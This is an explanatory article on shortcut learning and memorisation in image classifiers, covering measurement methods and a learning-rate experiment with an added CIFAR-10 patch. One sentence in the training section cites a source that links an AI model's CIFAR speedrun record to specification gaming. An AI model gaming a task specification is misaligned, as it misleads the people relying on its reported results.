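# Do image classifiers learn shortcuts before class features early in training?

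## What are shortcuts, class features and memorised examples?

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which pass the pixels through layers of simple arithmetic. Training uses pictures labelled by people to set the many adjustable numbers in this arithmetic, called parameters. It checks only whether the label is right, so a network can label a picture of a cow correctly by using the cow, the grass around it, or a speck that occurs only in that picture. Relying on the grass is called shortcut learning, and fitting the speck is a form of memorisation. Since at least 2017, researchers have asked in what order these ways of labelling appear during training, and whether the order affects which ones the finished network uses.

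### Training a classifier

Much of the research uses two small public datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST holds 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-10 is harder to classify. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The ten classes, with 6,000 photographs each, are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck.

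For each training image the network produces a probability for every class. A loss function turns the probabilities into a penalty. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 costs about 2.3. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, write the goal of training as making the average loss small. For N training images xᵢ with labels yᵢ, and a network f with parameters θ, that average is

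L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ).

Nothing in the formula refers to cows or grass.

Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, the computer works out how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves all the parameters in the direction that reduces it. This update changes the parameters θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of images, which makes the steps noisy. This version is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). One pass through all the training images is an epoch.

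*94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (Jordan, 2024) describes a baseline that trains on batches of 1,024 images, or about 49 steps per epoch, and reaches 94% test accuracy after 45 epochs. One researcher reported the same accuracy for a human in 2011. The learning rate rises for the first fifth of training and then falls to zero, a decrease called annealing. With further changes, Jordan's network of 1.97 million parameters reaches 94% in 9.9 epochs. By July 2026 an AI model, Claude Fable 5, had cut the training time to 1.828 seconds, according to *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*. CIFAR-10 is no longer much of a challenge, but it is useful for experiments because training is fast enough for an experimenter to alter the images, train hundreds of networks and compare them.

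The network is not trained on the test images, so its accuracy on them shows whether it generalises, meaning whether it can label new images correctly. But the test images normally come from the same source as the training images, so any accidental regularity in one set is also present in the other. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, point out that infinitely many functions fit a training set perfectly, and that developers have limited control over which one training produces.

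### Cows on grass, stars and moons

Suppose nearly every cow in a training set stands on grass. The cow's shape is a class feature (many papers say "core feature") because it defines the class and still predicts the label when the background changes. Grass is a spurious feature because it goes with the label in the training data but not in the setting where people will use the network. It is a shortcut only for a network that relies on it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) cites networks that fail on a cow at the beach, and one that labelled a green hillside with no animals as a herd of grazing sheep.

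Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, uses the example of sorting birds into landbirds and waterbirds. Water in the background is spurious if the task is to recognise the bird, but the bird is spurious if the task is to sort photographs by habitat. The survey also distinguishes correlations that exist in the world, such as waterbirds being on water, from those introduced during data collection, such as a photographer's signature that happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures. Experimenters deliberately create the second kind when they paste a coloured square onto every picture of one class.

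As a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network of three fully connected layers to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, go by location, or count the white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three also work on new images made the same way. When the researchers moved the objects to other positions, accuracy fell to chance, which showed that the network had gone by location. They write in *Shortcuts*, a plainer account of the same work in The Gradient, that shape and location are equally valid solutions given the training data, so there was no reason to expect the network to prefer shape.

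The type of network also affects whether it can learn the location shortcut. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position of the image, but it can still learn this shortcut if it ends in fully connected layers, which can use the position where a filter responded. VGG16 is one such network. In *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023), Murali, Puli and colleagues trained it on Japanese characters with a white square whose position gave away the class. It scored about 8% on the original characters, roughly what guessing among ten classes would give. Geirhos and colleagues' claim that a convolutional network could not take the location shortcut "by design" is therefore too strong as a general statement.

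### A disagreement over the word "shortcut"

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut by where it works and where it fails, regardless of how hard it was to learn. A rule that fits the training images but fails on new images from the same source is overfitting. A shortcut works on both sets of images but fails when conditions change, while the intended solution still works after the change.

Murali and colleagues object that a definition of this kind covers both harmful and harmless features. In one version of their paper, they write that "not all spurious correlations are shortcuts". They give the example of a network that classifies numbers as odd or even. In one version of the data, every odd number comes with a white patch. In another, each even number has a composite number in the corner of the image and each odd number has a prime. Both additions predict the label in training but not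 in the test. The white patch is easy to detect, but telling primes from composites is hard, and the network ignores the corner numbers. The researchers therefore call a spurious feature harmful for a given network only if breaking its link with the label would make the training labels harder for that network to predict.

On this view, the same feature can be a shortcut for one network and harmless for another. Murali and colleagues describe a white patch that sits at the bottom left of even digits and the bottom right of odd ones. An ordinary fully connected network can use the patch, but a network that processes pieces of the image separately and pools them without regard to position cannot.

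*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* says a shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. The survey adds that models sometimes do this even when the spurious correlation is not inherently easier to learn. If that is right, a definition that requires shortcuts to be easier to learn leaves out some of the cases people worry about. The survey also rejects Ye and colleagues' requirement that a spurious attribute be non-predictive of the label. A spurious feature can occur with the label in every training image, and many artificial ones do.

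The wider literature doesn't agree on what makes a correlation "spurious" either. Bell and Wang read 287 papers and found that 44% judged correlations by whether they generalise, 36% by relevance to the task, 28% by harmfulness and 18% by similarity to human judgement. Some papers used more than one of these criteria. Only 4% used the textbook statistical sense, in which "spurious" means "not causal".

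The definition of "shortcut" affects whether learning order is an open question. Murali and colleagues assume that networks learn easy features earlier. If only the easier feature counts as a shortcut, that assumption makes "networks learn shortcuts first" true almost by definition. If a shortcut is any spurious feature that the network relies on, experiments are needed to find out whether the network learns shortcuts or class features first.

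### Two things called memorisation

In everyday use a network memorises a picture if it can label that picture only because it trained on it. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, make this exact. Take a training set S and a training procedure A, and compare networks trained with and without example i:

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[correct on i after training on S] − Pr[correct on i after training on S without i].

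The probabilities are taken over the random parts of training, such as the starting values of the parameters. If 90% of networks label a picture correctly when it is in the training set and 20% do when it is missing, the picture's score is 0.7. The definition is still standard, and *Anatomy of a failure* (2026), a study of vision networks in scientific fields, uses it with little change.

Feldman and Zhang estimated that about 32% of the training images in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, have a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. Memorisation matters much less in MNIST, where the images vary little. The high-scoring images were a mixture of mislabelled images, outliers and unusual but genuine members of their class. Removing the high-scoring ImageNet images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing a random set of the same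 size. Memorising an unusual example can help a model classify a similar one in the test set, so memorisation can improve generalisation.

*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) defines memorisation more roughly, as whatever networks do when they train on noise, such as images with random labels. With random labels, this also amounts to memorising examples, because the network can do little else when what it learns from one image doesn't help it predict the label of the next.

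*Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate* (Li, Wei and Ma, 2019) uses "memorize" in a different sense, to mean fitting a pattern that has very few variants and recurs in many images, such as a fixed patch. Suppose 5,000 training pictures carry the same patch and the network labels them all by it. If the network were trained without one of these pictures, it would still label that picture correctly, because it would learn the patch from the other 4,999. Feldman and Zhang's score is therefore close to zero for every picture, so by their measure the network has memorised almost none of them, even though it has memorised the patch in Li, Wei and Ma's sense. The network will also correctly label any new image that carries the patch.

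### Easy to fit and easy to generalise

Li and colleagues also distinguish two meanings of "simple". A pattern is easy to fit if a simple function, such as a linear one, separates the classes. It is easy to generalise if it varies so little that a few examples are enough to learn it. They constructed two artificial patterns, each of which has one of these properties but not the other.

The easy-to-fit pattern consists of two clouds of random points in d dimensions, one for each class, with a narrow gap between them that lets a flat boundary separate them perfectly. Only one direction distinguishes the classes, and its contribution is of order 1/√d, while the noise in all directions together has length about 1. With few examples, many wrong boundaries fit as well as the right one, so the network needs a lot of data to find the right one.

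The easy-to-generalise pattern has only three variants, z − ζ, z and z + ζ, which point in nearly the same direction because the shift ζ is small. The middle one belongs to the positive class and the outer two to the negative class. A linear function cannot classify all three correctly, because its value at z is the average of its values at z − ζ and z + ζ. If both of those are negative, the value at z is negative too. Two hidden units are enough. One responds only to z − ζ and the other only to z + ζ, both lower the output, and a small positive constant makes the output positive at z. A handful of examples contains all the information a learner needs about the pattern.

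The examples of Murali and colleagues fill the other two cells.

| | Easy to generalise | Hard to generalise |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to fit** | A white patch that marks the odd numbers (Murali and colleagues) | Two noisy clouds with a narrow gap (Li and colleagues) |
| **Hard to fit** | Three nearly identical directions, the middle one in a different class (Li and colleagues) | A prime or composite number in the corner (Murali and colleagues); at the extreme, random labels, where nothing carries over to new images |

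Where class features belong in the table depends on the classes. A plain linear classifier gets about 88% of MNIST digits right, so much of what defines a digit is easy to fit. Cows and trucks, which appear in many poses and lighting conditions, are harder on both counts.

In ordinary photographs, the examples a network fits early also tend to be the ones it could do without. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) attributes this to overlap between examples. Pictures that have a lot in common push the parameters in the same direction, so the network fits them sooner and depends less on any one of them. When the researchers trained a network on a single picture at a time, it no longer fit the "easy" ones faster. It did so only when it trained on enough of them together. Experimenters build artificial patterns partly because natural images seldom have one of these properties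 without the other.

### What "shortcuts first" can mean

Whether class features are learned first depends on what they are compared with. Early evidence suggests that networks don't start by memorising single examples. Arpit and colleagues found that they learn simple shared patterns before they memorise. When the comparison is with a recurring pattern that has few variants, the order can depend on the training settings. Li and colleagues proved this for a two-layer network and data containing both of their artificial patterns. With a large initial learning rate, the network learns the easy-to-fit pattern first and the three-direction pattern only after annealing. With a small learning rate, it learns the three-direction pattern first. They found a similar dependence when they added a small patch to CIFAR-10 images. Some spurious features may never be learned, as Murali and colleagues saw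 when they paired each object with a second image that was harder to classify.

"First" is also ambiguous about time. Geirhos and colleagues' definition applies to whatever rule a network uses when it is tested. A network might use grass as a shortcut after one epoch and the outline of the cow after ten. It might also start with the outline and later come to depend on grass because grass helps it classify a few cows that are hard to make out. A single test at the end of training shows which feature the network relies on, but not which it learned first.

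## How can one measure what a network has learned during training?

To follow the order in which a network learns features, experimenters test it at regular points in training, usually after each epoch. Accuracy on ordinary test images reveals little about this order, because a network can reach the same accuracy by relying on different features. In *Shortcut Learning Through the Lens of Early Training Dynamics*, an early version of *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on pictures made of two stacked images, one containing the class feature and the other a spurious feature. On all six versions of this two-class task, the networks scored about 99% or more on ordinary test pictures. With the spurious half blanked out, accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 99.5%.

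### Four test sets

Suppose most pictures in a training set contain a small patch whose pattern correlates with the label. Four sets of test images can separate what the network has learned about the patch from what it has learned about the object. This table gives invented accuracies for one network with ten classes, so guessing would give 10%.

| Test set | Example | Epoch 2 | Epoch 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
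| Clean | A truck without a patch | 25% | 84% |
| Patch-only | The truck patch on a blank background | 97% | 99% |
| Mixed | A truck with the truck patch | 97% | 99% |
| Conflict: answer follows the object | A truck with the cat patch, labelled "truck" | 2% | 9% |
| Conflict: answer follows the patch | A truck with the cat patch, labelled "cat" | 95% | 88% |

At epoch 2 the network has learned the patch and very little about objects. By epoch 60 it has learned the objects too, and labels 84% of the clean pictures correctly, but it still follows the patch 88% of the time when the patch and object indicate different classes. This can happen because a classifier computes a score for each class and picks the highest. If the cat patch adds 6 points to "cat" and the shape of a truck adds 3 points to "truck", the network predicts "truck" for a truck alone and "cat" for a truck with the cat patch.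 Another network could match this one on the first three tests but follow the object in most conflicts, so only the conflict test would distinguish them. Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021), in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, built a test of this kind from CIFAR-10 and called its pictures "incongruent".

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, used a test in which half the cases match and half conflict. Most of their experiments use strings of +1s and −1s in place of photographs. One function of the string gives the label. A second, spurious function depends on other positions in the string and agrees with the label in, for example, 90% of the training strings, but in only half of the test strings. For each function f, and a network with output h(x), they compute

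average of f(x) · sign(h(x)) over the test strings.

This measure is the share of strings on which the network agrees with f, minus the share on which it disagrees. A network that relies entirely on the spurious function scores 1 for that function and 0 for the function that gives the label.

In this test every input looks like a training input. Blanking out part of a picture often produces something that never occurred in training, so accuracy may fall because the picture is unfamiliar and not only because a feature is missing. A blank can also act as a feature. In one of Murali and colleagues' datasets, a white patch marks only one of the two classes. A network that relies on the patch would put every blanked picture in the unpatched class and get half of them right, the same accuracy as guessing. Li and colleagues largely avoided the problem by including some clean and some patch-only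 pictures in the training data.

### How many pictures taught the network about objects?

If a network trained on patched pictures scores 70% on clean ones, that score alone does not show whether it learned about objects from nearly all of its training pictures or from only a few. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, 10,000 of the 50,000 training pictures never carried a patch. A network that ignored the object whenever a patch was present would learn about objects from those 10,000 pictures alone. Li and colleagues therefore trained the same type of network on 10,000 clean pictures, and again on the full clean dataset, for comparison. With a small learning rate, the network trained on patched pictures reached 70%, compared with 65% for 10,000 clean pictures and 83% for the full clean dataset, which suggests that it learned little about objects from most of the patched pictures.

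The comparison works only if all the networks share the same training settings. With a large learning rate, 10,000 clean pictures were enough to reach 76% accuracy, so comparing the 70% with that result would have made it look misleadingly poor. The method also gives only an equivalent number of pictures. A network that learned a little from every picture could reach the same clean accuracy as one that learned a lot from a fifth of them.

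### Linear probes

The tests above use only the network's answers. A linear probe tests whether a feature can be read from the layers inside. Each layer turns a picture into a list of numbers, called activations. The experimenter takes the activations h from one layer and trains a separate, simple classifier on them:

probabilities = softmax(Wh + b).

Here W and b are the probe's own parameters, and softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities. The network's parameters do not change, which is why Alain and Bengio (2016) compared probes to thermometers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. If the probe does well on new pictures, the layer holds the feature in a form that a weighted sum can pick out.

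A layer can hold information about a feature without making it easy to use. Alain and Bengio point out that a layer cannot contain more information about the picture than the layer before it, but it can make that information easier to use. They placed probes in ResNet-50, a deep network trained on ImageNet. The probes' error in naming the class fell from 99% at the raw pixels to 31% at the last block of layers.

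An experimenter training a network on images with added patches could fit two probes after every epoch, one for the object and one for the patch. The images used to fit the probes should pair objects and patches at random, because if each object always appeared with the same patch, the object probe could succeed by detecting the patch.

A successful probe doesn't prove that training taught the network anything. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) reports that probes recovered colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained network with random parameters. On another dataset, they recovered shape and texture with more than 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing. Alain and Bengio saw something similar on MNIST, where random layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. The right baseline is therefore the same probe on the untrained network, rather than chance.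 Probes on large layers can also overfit because they may have millions of inputs. Alain and Bengio dealt with this by using a random subset of the activations or by averaging them across positions in the image.

A network can also carry a feature that it doesn't use in its answers. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), a study of language models, describes probes that did considerably better than chance on a property that occurred at random and had no bearing on the task. Qiu and colleagues retrained only the last layer of their networks, which amounts to probing the layer before it, and found that the spurious function remained readable even after the networks had fully learned the function that gives the label. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) reports that retraining the last layer on examples that break the spurious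 link changes how much the spurious feature counts in the prediction, but not how readable that feature is.

Probes remain a standard tool. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for interpreting networks, notes that probes have outperformed newer techniques at detecting known concepts. But they need labelled examples of each concept, so they cannot reveal a shortcut that nobody has thought of.

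### Prediction depth

Prediction depth needs no list of suspected features. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, introduced it as a measure of how much of the network a picture needs before the answer is settled. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run all the training pictures through the trained network and record their activations after several layers. The raw pixels count as layer 0, and the final probabilities count as the last layer.
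2. Run the picture of interest through the same layers. At each one, find the 30 training pictures with the most similar activations and note the commonest label among them.
3. Find the earliest layer from which this label matches the network's final answer and keeps matching at every later layer. The number of that layer is the prediction depth.

Suppose the most common labels at layers 0 to 5 are cat, dog, cat, dog, dog and dog, and the network's answer is "dog". The depth is 3. The match at layer 1 doesn't count because the label changes back to cat at layer 2.

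Baldock and colleagues chose nearest neighbours over linear probes because a linear classifier could already separate all the CIFAR-10 training pictures after the first convolution, so linear probes would have made nearly every training picture look easy.

A low depth means that the network settles on an answer in its early layers, whether or not the answer is right. For example, when the network had not trained on such a picture, even its early layers grouped a picture of birds flying against a blue sky with airplanes, but when it had, it needed its late layers to group the picture with other birds.

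Depth is useful for studying learning order because it is related to when a network settles on its answer for a picture. Baldock and colleagues trained 250 networks on each of four datasets and also recorded the training step after which the answer for each picture stopped changing. Networks settled earlier, on average, on pictures with a lower depth. But the measure applies to whole pictures, so if a picture contains both a patch and an object, a low depth does not show which of them made it easy. Murali and colleagues, who used the measure on medical images, treat a cluster of low depths early in training as a warning of a possible shortcut, though someone still has to judge whether the task should be that easy.

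Half-trained networks need a modified definition of depth, because their predictions may not have settled at any layer. With two classes, Murali and colleagues ignore a layer if the picture's neighbours there are split almost evenly between the classes. If this happens at each of the last three layers, the picture's depth is undefined.

The training method also affects depth. In one experiment, Baldock and colleagues used a loss that stops changing the parameters once an answer is correct, and took very small steps, each computed on the whole training set. Training pictures of the same class then came together only in the last layers, so many pictures that would have been easy under ordinary training had a high depth. It is therefore hard to compare depths from networks with different training settings.

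### The memorisation score

A picture can have a high depth without being memorised. The memorisation score measures memorisation directly. It is the chance that the network labels a picture correctly when the picture is in the training set, minus the chance when it is left out. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, introduced the score and suggested calling a label memorised if its score is above a fixed value such as 0.5. Averaged over all the training images, the score equals the expected gap between training accuracy and accuracy on new images.

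Leaving out one picture at a time would take millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 pictures. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 2,000 to 4,000 networks per dataset, each on a random 70% of the pictures. Each picture is then missing from the training sets of about 30% of the networks, so the same networks can be used to score every picture. For example, with 400 networks, a picture might be in the training sets of 280 and missing from those of the other 120. If 277 of the 280 label it correctly, but only 18 of the 120 do, its score is 277/280 − 18/120, or about 0.99 − 0.15 = 0.84.

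Feldman and Zhang also tried training the full network once and then retraining only its last layer on each random subset. This version failed completely to detect memorised examples, which suggests that most memorising happens in the earlier layers.

In *What do larger image classifiers memorise?*, Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023) used 400 random subsets to compute the score for networks of different sizes. On CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, they compared networks with 8 to 110 layers. The average score rose with depth up to 20 layers, because accuracy on included pictures rose faster than accuracy on left-out pictures. It then fell slightly, because accuracy on included pictures was already close to 100% and only accuracy on left-out pictures could still improve. On ImageNet, the networks never fitted all their training pictures, and the average score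 kept rising with size.

Larger networks had more pictures with scores near 0 and also more with scores near 1, which the average doesn't show. If changes smaller than 0.1 are ignored, the score stayed the same across network sizes for about 40% of the CIFAR-100 pictures, rose for 30%, rose and then fell for 19%, and fell for 11%. Many of the pictures with rising scores were ambiguous or mislabelled. According to the paper's abstract, larger networks memorise most examples less, but these counts don't support "most". Even including the pictures whose scores rose first, scores fell for 29% of the pictures, or 46% if the cut-off is 0.05 instead of 0.1.

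Lukasik and colleagues also tested two measures that need less computation: prediction depth and the average probability the network gives the correct label during training. Earlier work had found that both correlate with how well networks label left-out pictures, but neither reproduced the split. They can help to rank pictures by difficulty, but they are poor substitutes for the score for estimating how many pictures a network has memorised.

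The score normally describes networks at the end of training. To learn when memorisation happens, an experimenter would have to save all 400 networks at several epochs and compute the score at each epoch.

### When does a feature count as learned?

All the measures change gradually, so what the network "learned first" depends on the threshold the experimenter chooses. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that patch-only accuracy rises from 60% after epoch 2 to 78% after epoch 10, while clean accuracy rises from 35% to 82%. The network learned the patch first if "learned" means reaching 50% accuracy, but it learned the objects first if "learned" means reaching 80%.

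The highest accuracy a network can reach may also differ between features. A network might reach 100% on patches but never more than 90% on objects, and with a threshold of 95% it would never count as having learned the objects. Qiu and colleagues set the threshold at a score of 0.95 on their scale from −1 to 1, which requires the network to agree with the function on 97.5% of the test strings. That is reasonable for artificial data that a network can learn perfectly, but too strict for most photographs. Qiu and colleagues also found that the network sometimes learned the spurious function and the function that gives the label at the same time, in stages, so neither was clearly first.

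The interval between tests matters too. With 50,000 pictures and batches of 128, one epoch has 391 steps. If a network learns the patch in the first 50 steps and some simple object features in the next 200, a test at the end of the epoch would detect both but not show which came first. Frequent tests at the start of training can separate them, but the network's answers may still fluctuate from step to step. Baldock and colleagues' rule is sensitive to these fluctuations because it dates learning from the last change of answer. If the network labels a picture correctly from epoch 1 but gets it wrong once in epoch 59, the rule counts the picture as learned at the end of training.

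## Does a network learn an added patch before it learns the objects?

The order depends on the learning rate, at least for the patch that Li and colleagues designed for CIFAR-10. With a small learning rate, their network learned the patch almost at once and learned comparatively little about the objects. With a large learning rate, it learned about the objects for 30 epochs and learned the patch only after the researchers lowered the rate. Later experiments with other spurious features also show that a large learning rate helps a network use class features, but they don't consistently show that it makes the network learn those features first.

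### How the patch works

The patch is a block of 7 by 7 pixels at the centre of the image. Before training, the researchers drew one random pattern z for all the patches and another random pattern ζᵢ for each of the ten classes. A photograph of class i gets either z + ζᵢ or z − ζᵢ. The values in z have a standard deviation of 1.25, compared with about 1 for ordinary CIFAR-10 pixels. The values in ζᵢ lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so the patches of different classes look almost identical.

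Only 20 different patches appear on the photographs, two for each class, so a network can learn them from a few examples. Patches that appear without a photograph vary a little more, because the researchers multiply ζᵢ by a random number between −1.75 and 1.75. When that number is close to zero, the patch contains almost no information about the class.

The patch is easy to generalise, in the terms introduced earlier, because it varies little. But it is hard to fit because a linear classifier cannot use it reliably, for much the same reason that such a classifier cannot separate Li and colleagues' three directions. If the classifier scores "cat" above "dog" on both cat patches, it must also do so on their average, which is z. The two dog patches have the same average, so the classifier cannot also score "dog" above "cat" on both of them.

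Of the 50,000 training images, 10,000 never carry a patch. Each time one of the other 40,000 comes up, the program shows the patch alone with probability 0.2, and otherwise adds the patch to the photograph. About 20% of the updates use clean images, 16% use the patch alone and 64% use both. The patch always agrees with the label. The program adds the patch to the pixel values instead of replacing them, so the photograph partly obscures the faint class pattern.

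### Three ways of training on the same images

Li and colleagues trained a convolutional network, WideResNet16, on the same images and patches in three runs of 60 epochs. The first run started with a learning rate of 0.1 and lowered it to 0.004 at epoch 30. The second used 0.004 throughout. The third did too, but it also added random noise to the inputs of the network's hidden units and reduced the noise to almost nothing after epoch 30.

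| Training | Mixed accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, lowered to 0.004 at epoch 30 | 95.35% | 87.61% |
| 0.004 throughout | 92.83% | 69.89% |
| 0.004 throughout, with noise at first | 94.43% | 81.36% |

Patch-only accuracy rose quickly in the run with a small learning rate and no noise, but only after epoch 30 in the other two runs. The three networks ended within 3 points of each other on mixed images, but the best and worst differed by almost 18 points on clean images.

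Part of this gap is unrelated to the patch, because large learning rates also give better results on ordinary CIFAR-10. The controls make it possible to estimate how much of the gap this explains.

| Learning rate | 10,000 clean images | Patched dataset | 50,000 clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 65% | 70% | 83% |
| Large, then lowered | 76% | 88% | 90% |

When trained on the full clean dataset, the large-rate network scores 7 points higher than the small-rate network. When trained on the patched dataset, it scores about 18 points higher, so the patch accounts for roughly 11 of those points. Training on the patched dataset instead of the full clean one lowered the small-rate network's score by 13 points and the large-rate network's by only 2. The small-rate network learned little about objects from most of the patched photographs. The large-rate network must have learned about objects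 from many of them, and it had 30 epochs to do so before it learned the patch.

The large-rate network learned the objects first but still used the patch later. It was about 8 points more accurate on mixed images than on clean ones. Li and colleagues tested on clean, mixed and patch-only images, but not on images where the patch and the object indicate different classes, so their results don't show which of the two either network would follow.

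### Why noisy updates can block the patch

To explain the result, Li and colleagues proved two theorems about a simpler case, with two classes and a two-layer network. Each example can contain one or both of two components, P and Q. P represents the objects and is the pair of noisy clouds described earlier, which a flat boundary can separate. Q represents the patch and is a set of three directions, z − ζ, z and z + ζ, with the middle one in a different class from the other two. In the informal version of the theory, 20% of the examples contain only P, 20% contain only Q, and 60% contain both.

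With a small learning rate, the network quickly learns Q and uses it to correctly label the 60% of examples that contain both components. These examples then contribute little to learning P, because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks as the predicted probability of the right label rises. When that probability rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the gradient with respect to the network's output falls to one-fiftieth of its earlier size. The network must therefore learn P mostly from the 20% of examples that contain only P, which are too few for such a noisy pattern.

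With a large learning rate, the network learns P first, from all 80% of the examples that contain it. It learns Q after annealing. By then it can learn much only from the examples without P, but these are enough because Q has so few variants.

Noise keeps the network from learning Q straight away at the large learning rate. Each hidden unit outputs zero unless its weighted sum of the inputs is positive. To tell z from its two neighbours, the network needs units that switch on or off between them, but few do because the three points are so close together. Li and colleagues assume that every update includes random Gaussian noise. A large learning rate multiplies this noise, which keeps changing which units switch between the points, so the network cannot use those units to tell the points apart.

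The proof makes this precise. Let g be the part of the network's output that comes from Q. Before annealing,

|g(z + ζ) + g(z − ζ) − 2g(z)| is at most of order d^(−1/4),

ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of dimensions of each component. For a linear function this expression is exactly zero. The network is thus almost linear across the three points, and a linear function cannot separate them. P does not have this problem, because the same flat boundary is right whichever units are on. After annealing, the noise is too weak to move many units, so the network can learn Q without losing P.

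In the theorem, annealing starts when the training loss falls to about q log 2, where q is the share of examples that contain only Q. A network that has learned P well but still guesses on those examples has about this loss, because guessing between two classes gives a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, per example.

The formal theorems don't use the 20/20/60 split. They set the number of training examples to N = d/κ², where κ is a small number, and make the share of examples with only P, called p, about κ²/2. That leaves only about d/2 examples with P alone, which is not enough to locate a boundary in d dimensions. The examples that contain P with or without Q number far more than d when κ is small. The test errors are then:

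- large rate, then annealing: at most O(pκ log(1/ε₁))
- small rate throughout: at least Ω(p).

Here ε₁ is how close the loss must come to q log 2 before annealing starts, and O and Ω omit constant factors. The small-rate network gets some fixed share of the P-only test examples wrong, however small κ is. For the large-rate network, that share shrinks with κ, apart from the logarithm. Both errors can be small because p is small. Since the bounds omit constants, we also can't use them to find the value of κ at which the difference would become noticeable. They therefore support the direction of the CIFAR-10 result but not its size.

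If noise in the updates delays learning of the patch, then adding noise should have the same effect without a large learning rate. Li and colleagues proved this in their simplified case, provided the noise is added to the hidden units' inputs before the activation function and later removed. The third training run used a practical version of this method, which raised clean accuracy from 70% to 81%. In a separate experiment on ordinary CIFAR-10, the same kind of noise raised accuracy with a small learning rate from 84.93% to 89.65%, compared with 90.41% for a large rate, so some of the benefit does not depend on an added patch. The researchers tuned the amount of noise and reported a single trial on the ordinary images.

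### Why "easy patterns first" doesn't describe the result

The small-rate network learned the patch first, although the patch is hard to fit. If "easy" means that a linear function can fit the pattern, this network learned the harder pattern first. If "easy" means that a few examples are enough to learn the pattern, it learned the easier one first, but the large-rate network did not. Because the two networks learned the patterns in different orders, no single ranking of patterns by ease predicts the order in both runs.

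*How Does Learning Rate Decay Help Modern Neural Networks?* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) seems at first to contradict Li and colleagues' results. It used an artificial dataset with ten classes, in which half the examples contained simple patterns and half contained complex ones. A class had 10 simple patterns or 100 complex ones, and each pattern was a point in three-dimensional space that can be pictured as a colour. With a large initial learning rate, the network quickly learned the simple patterns, and most of its later improvement on the complex ones came when the rate fell. Li and colleagues' patch also has few variants, but with a large initial rate their network learned it last.

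The likely reason is the distance between classes. The simple half of the dataset has 100 points to tell apart and the complex half has 1,000, so the complex points are probably closer together and need finer distinctions. Li and colleagues' patches differ from one another by less than a tenth of their own strength. Noisy updates interfere with fine distinctions, so they can disrupt the learning of a pattern that has few variants if those variants are nearly the same.

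You et al. also found that a small constant learning rate did about as well as a large one followed by annealing, until they added 10% noisy data. The small-rate network then fitted more of the noise and did worse on the complex patterns. They think a large initial rate helps mainly by keeping the network from memorising noisy examples. This is different from delaying the learning of a patch, because the patch reliably indicates the label in every training image that carries it.

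### How far the patch experiment generalises

The experiment shows that the learning rate can reverse the order, but not how often. Li and colleagues chose the strength of the patch so that networks trained at the two learning rates would respond to it differently. They note that with a badly chosen strength, both networks might make no use of the patch or both might overfit to it. All three runs also used the same random draw of z and ζ. Repeating the experiment with new draws and a range of strengths would show the range of conditions under which the order reverses.

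The experiment also matches the theory only loosely. The theorem requires that a linear function can fit P but not the other pattern, while in the CIFAR-10 experiment both the objects and the patch need a non-linear network. The objects may just depend less than the patch on fine distinctions that noise can upset.

The theorem also assumes Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction. In ordinary training, the noise comes from the choice of images in each batch, and it depends on the images and on the network's current state. Li and colleagues left that case to future work.

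Experiments without batch noise give some support to their emphasis on it. You et al. trained a network on all of CIFAR-10 as a single batch, which removes the noise, and found that lowering the learning rate made almost no difference to final accuracy, whereas it made a clear difference with small random batches. The two cases are not fully comparable, because without batch noise even a mildly larger rate made training diverge, so they could not test a very large one. *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (2022) reports that full-batch training with large steps did not improve the test loss or make the network rely on as few features as SGD did.

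Noise is not the only possible cause. Li and colleagues argue that the order of learning matters only because a neural network's loss has many low points. If there were just one, training would end there whatever the network learned first. *Learning Rate Annealing Can Provably Help Generalization, Even for Convex Problems* (Nakkiran, 2020) gives a counterexample with one lowest point and no noise. A linear model has two parameters, one for each of two equally common features, and trains on three examples with one feature each. With probability 3/4, one feature appears twice and the other once. Errors on the feature that appears twice then count twice as much in the training loss as errors on the other, although both count equally in the test loss.

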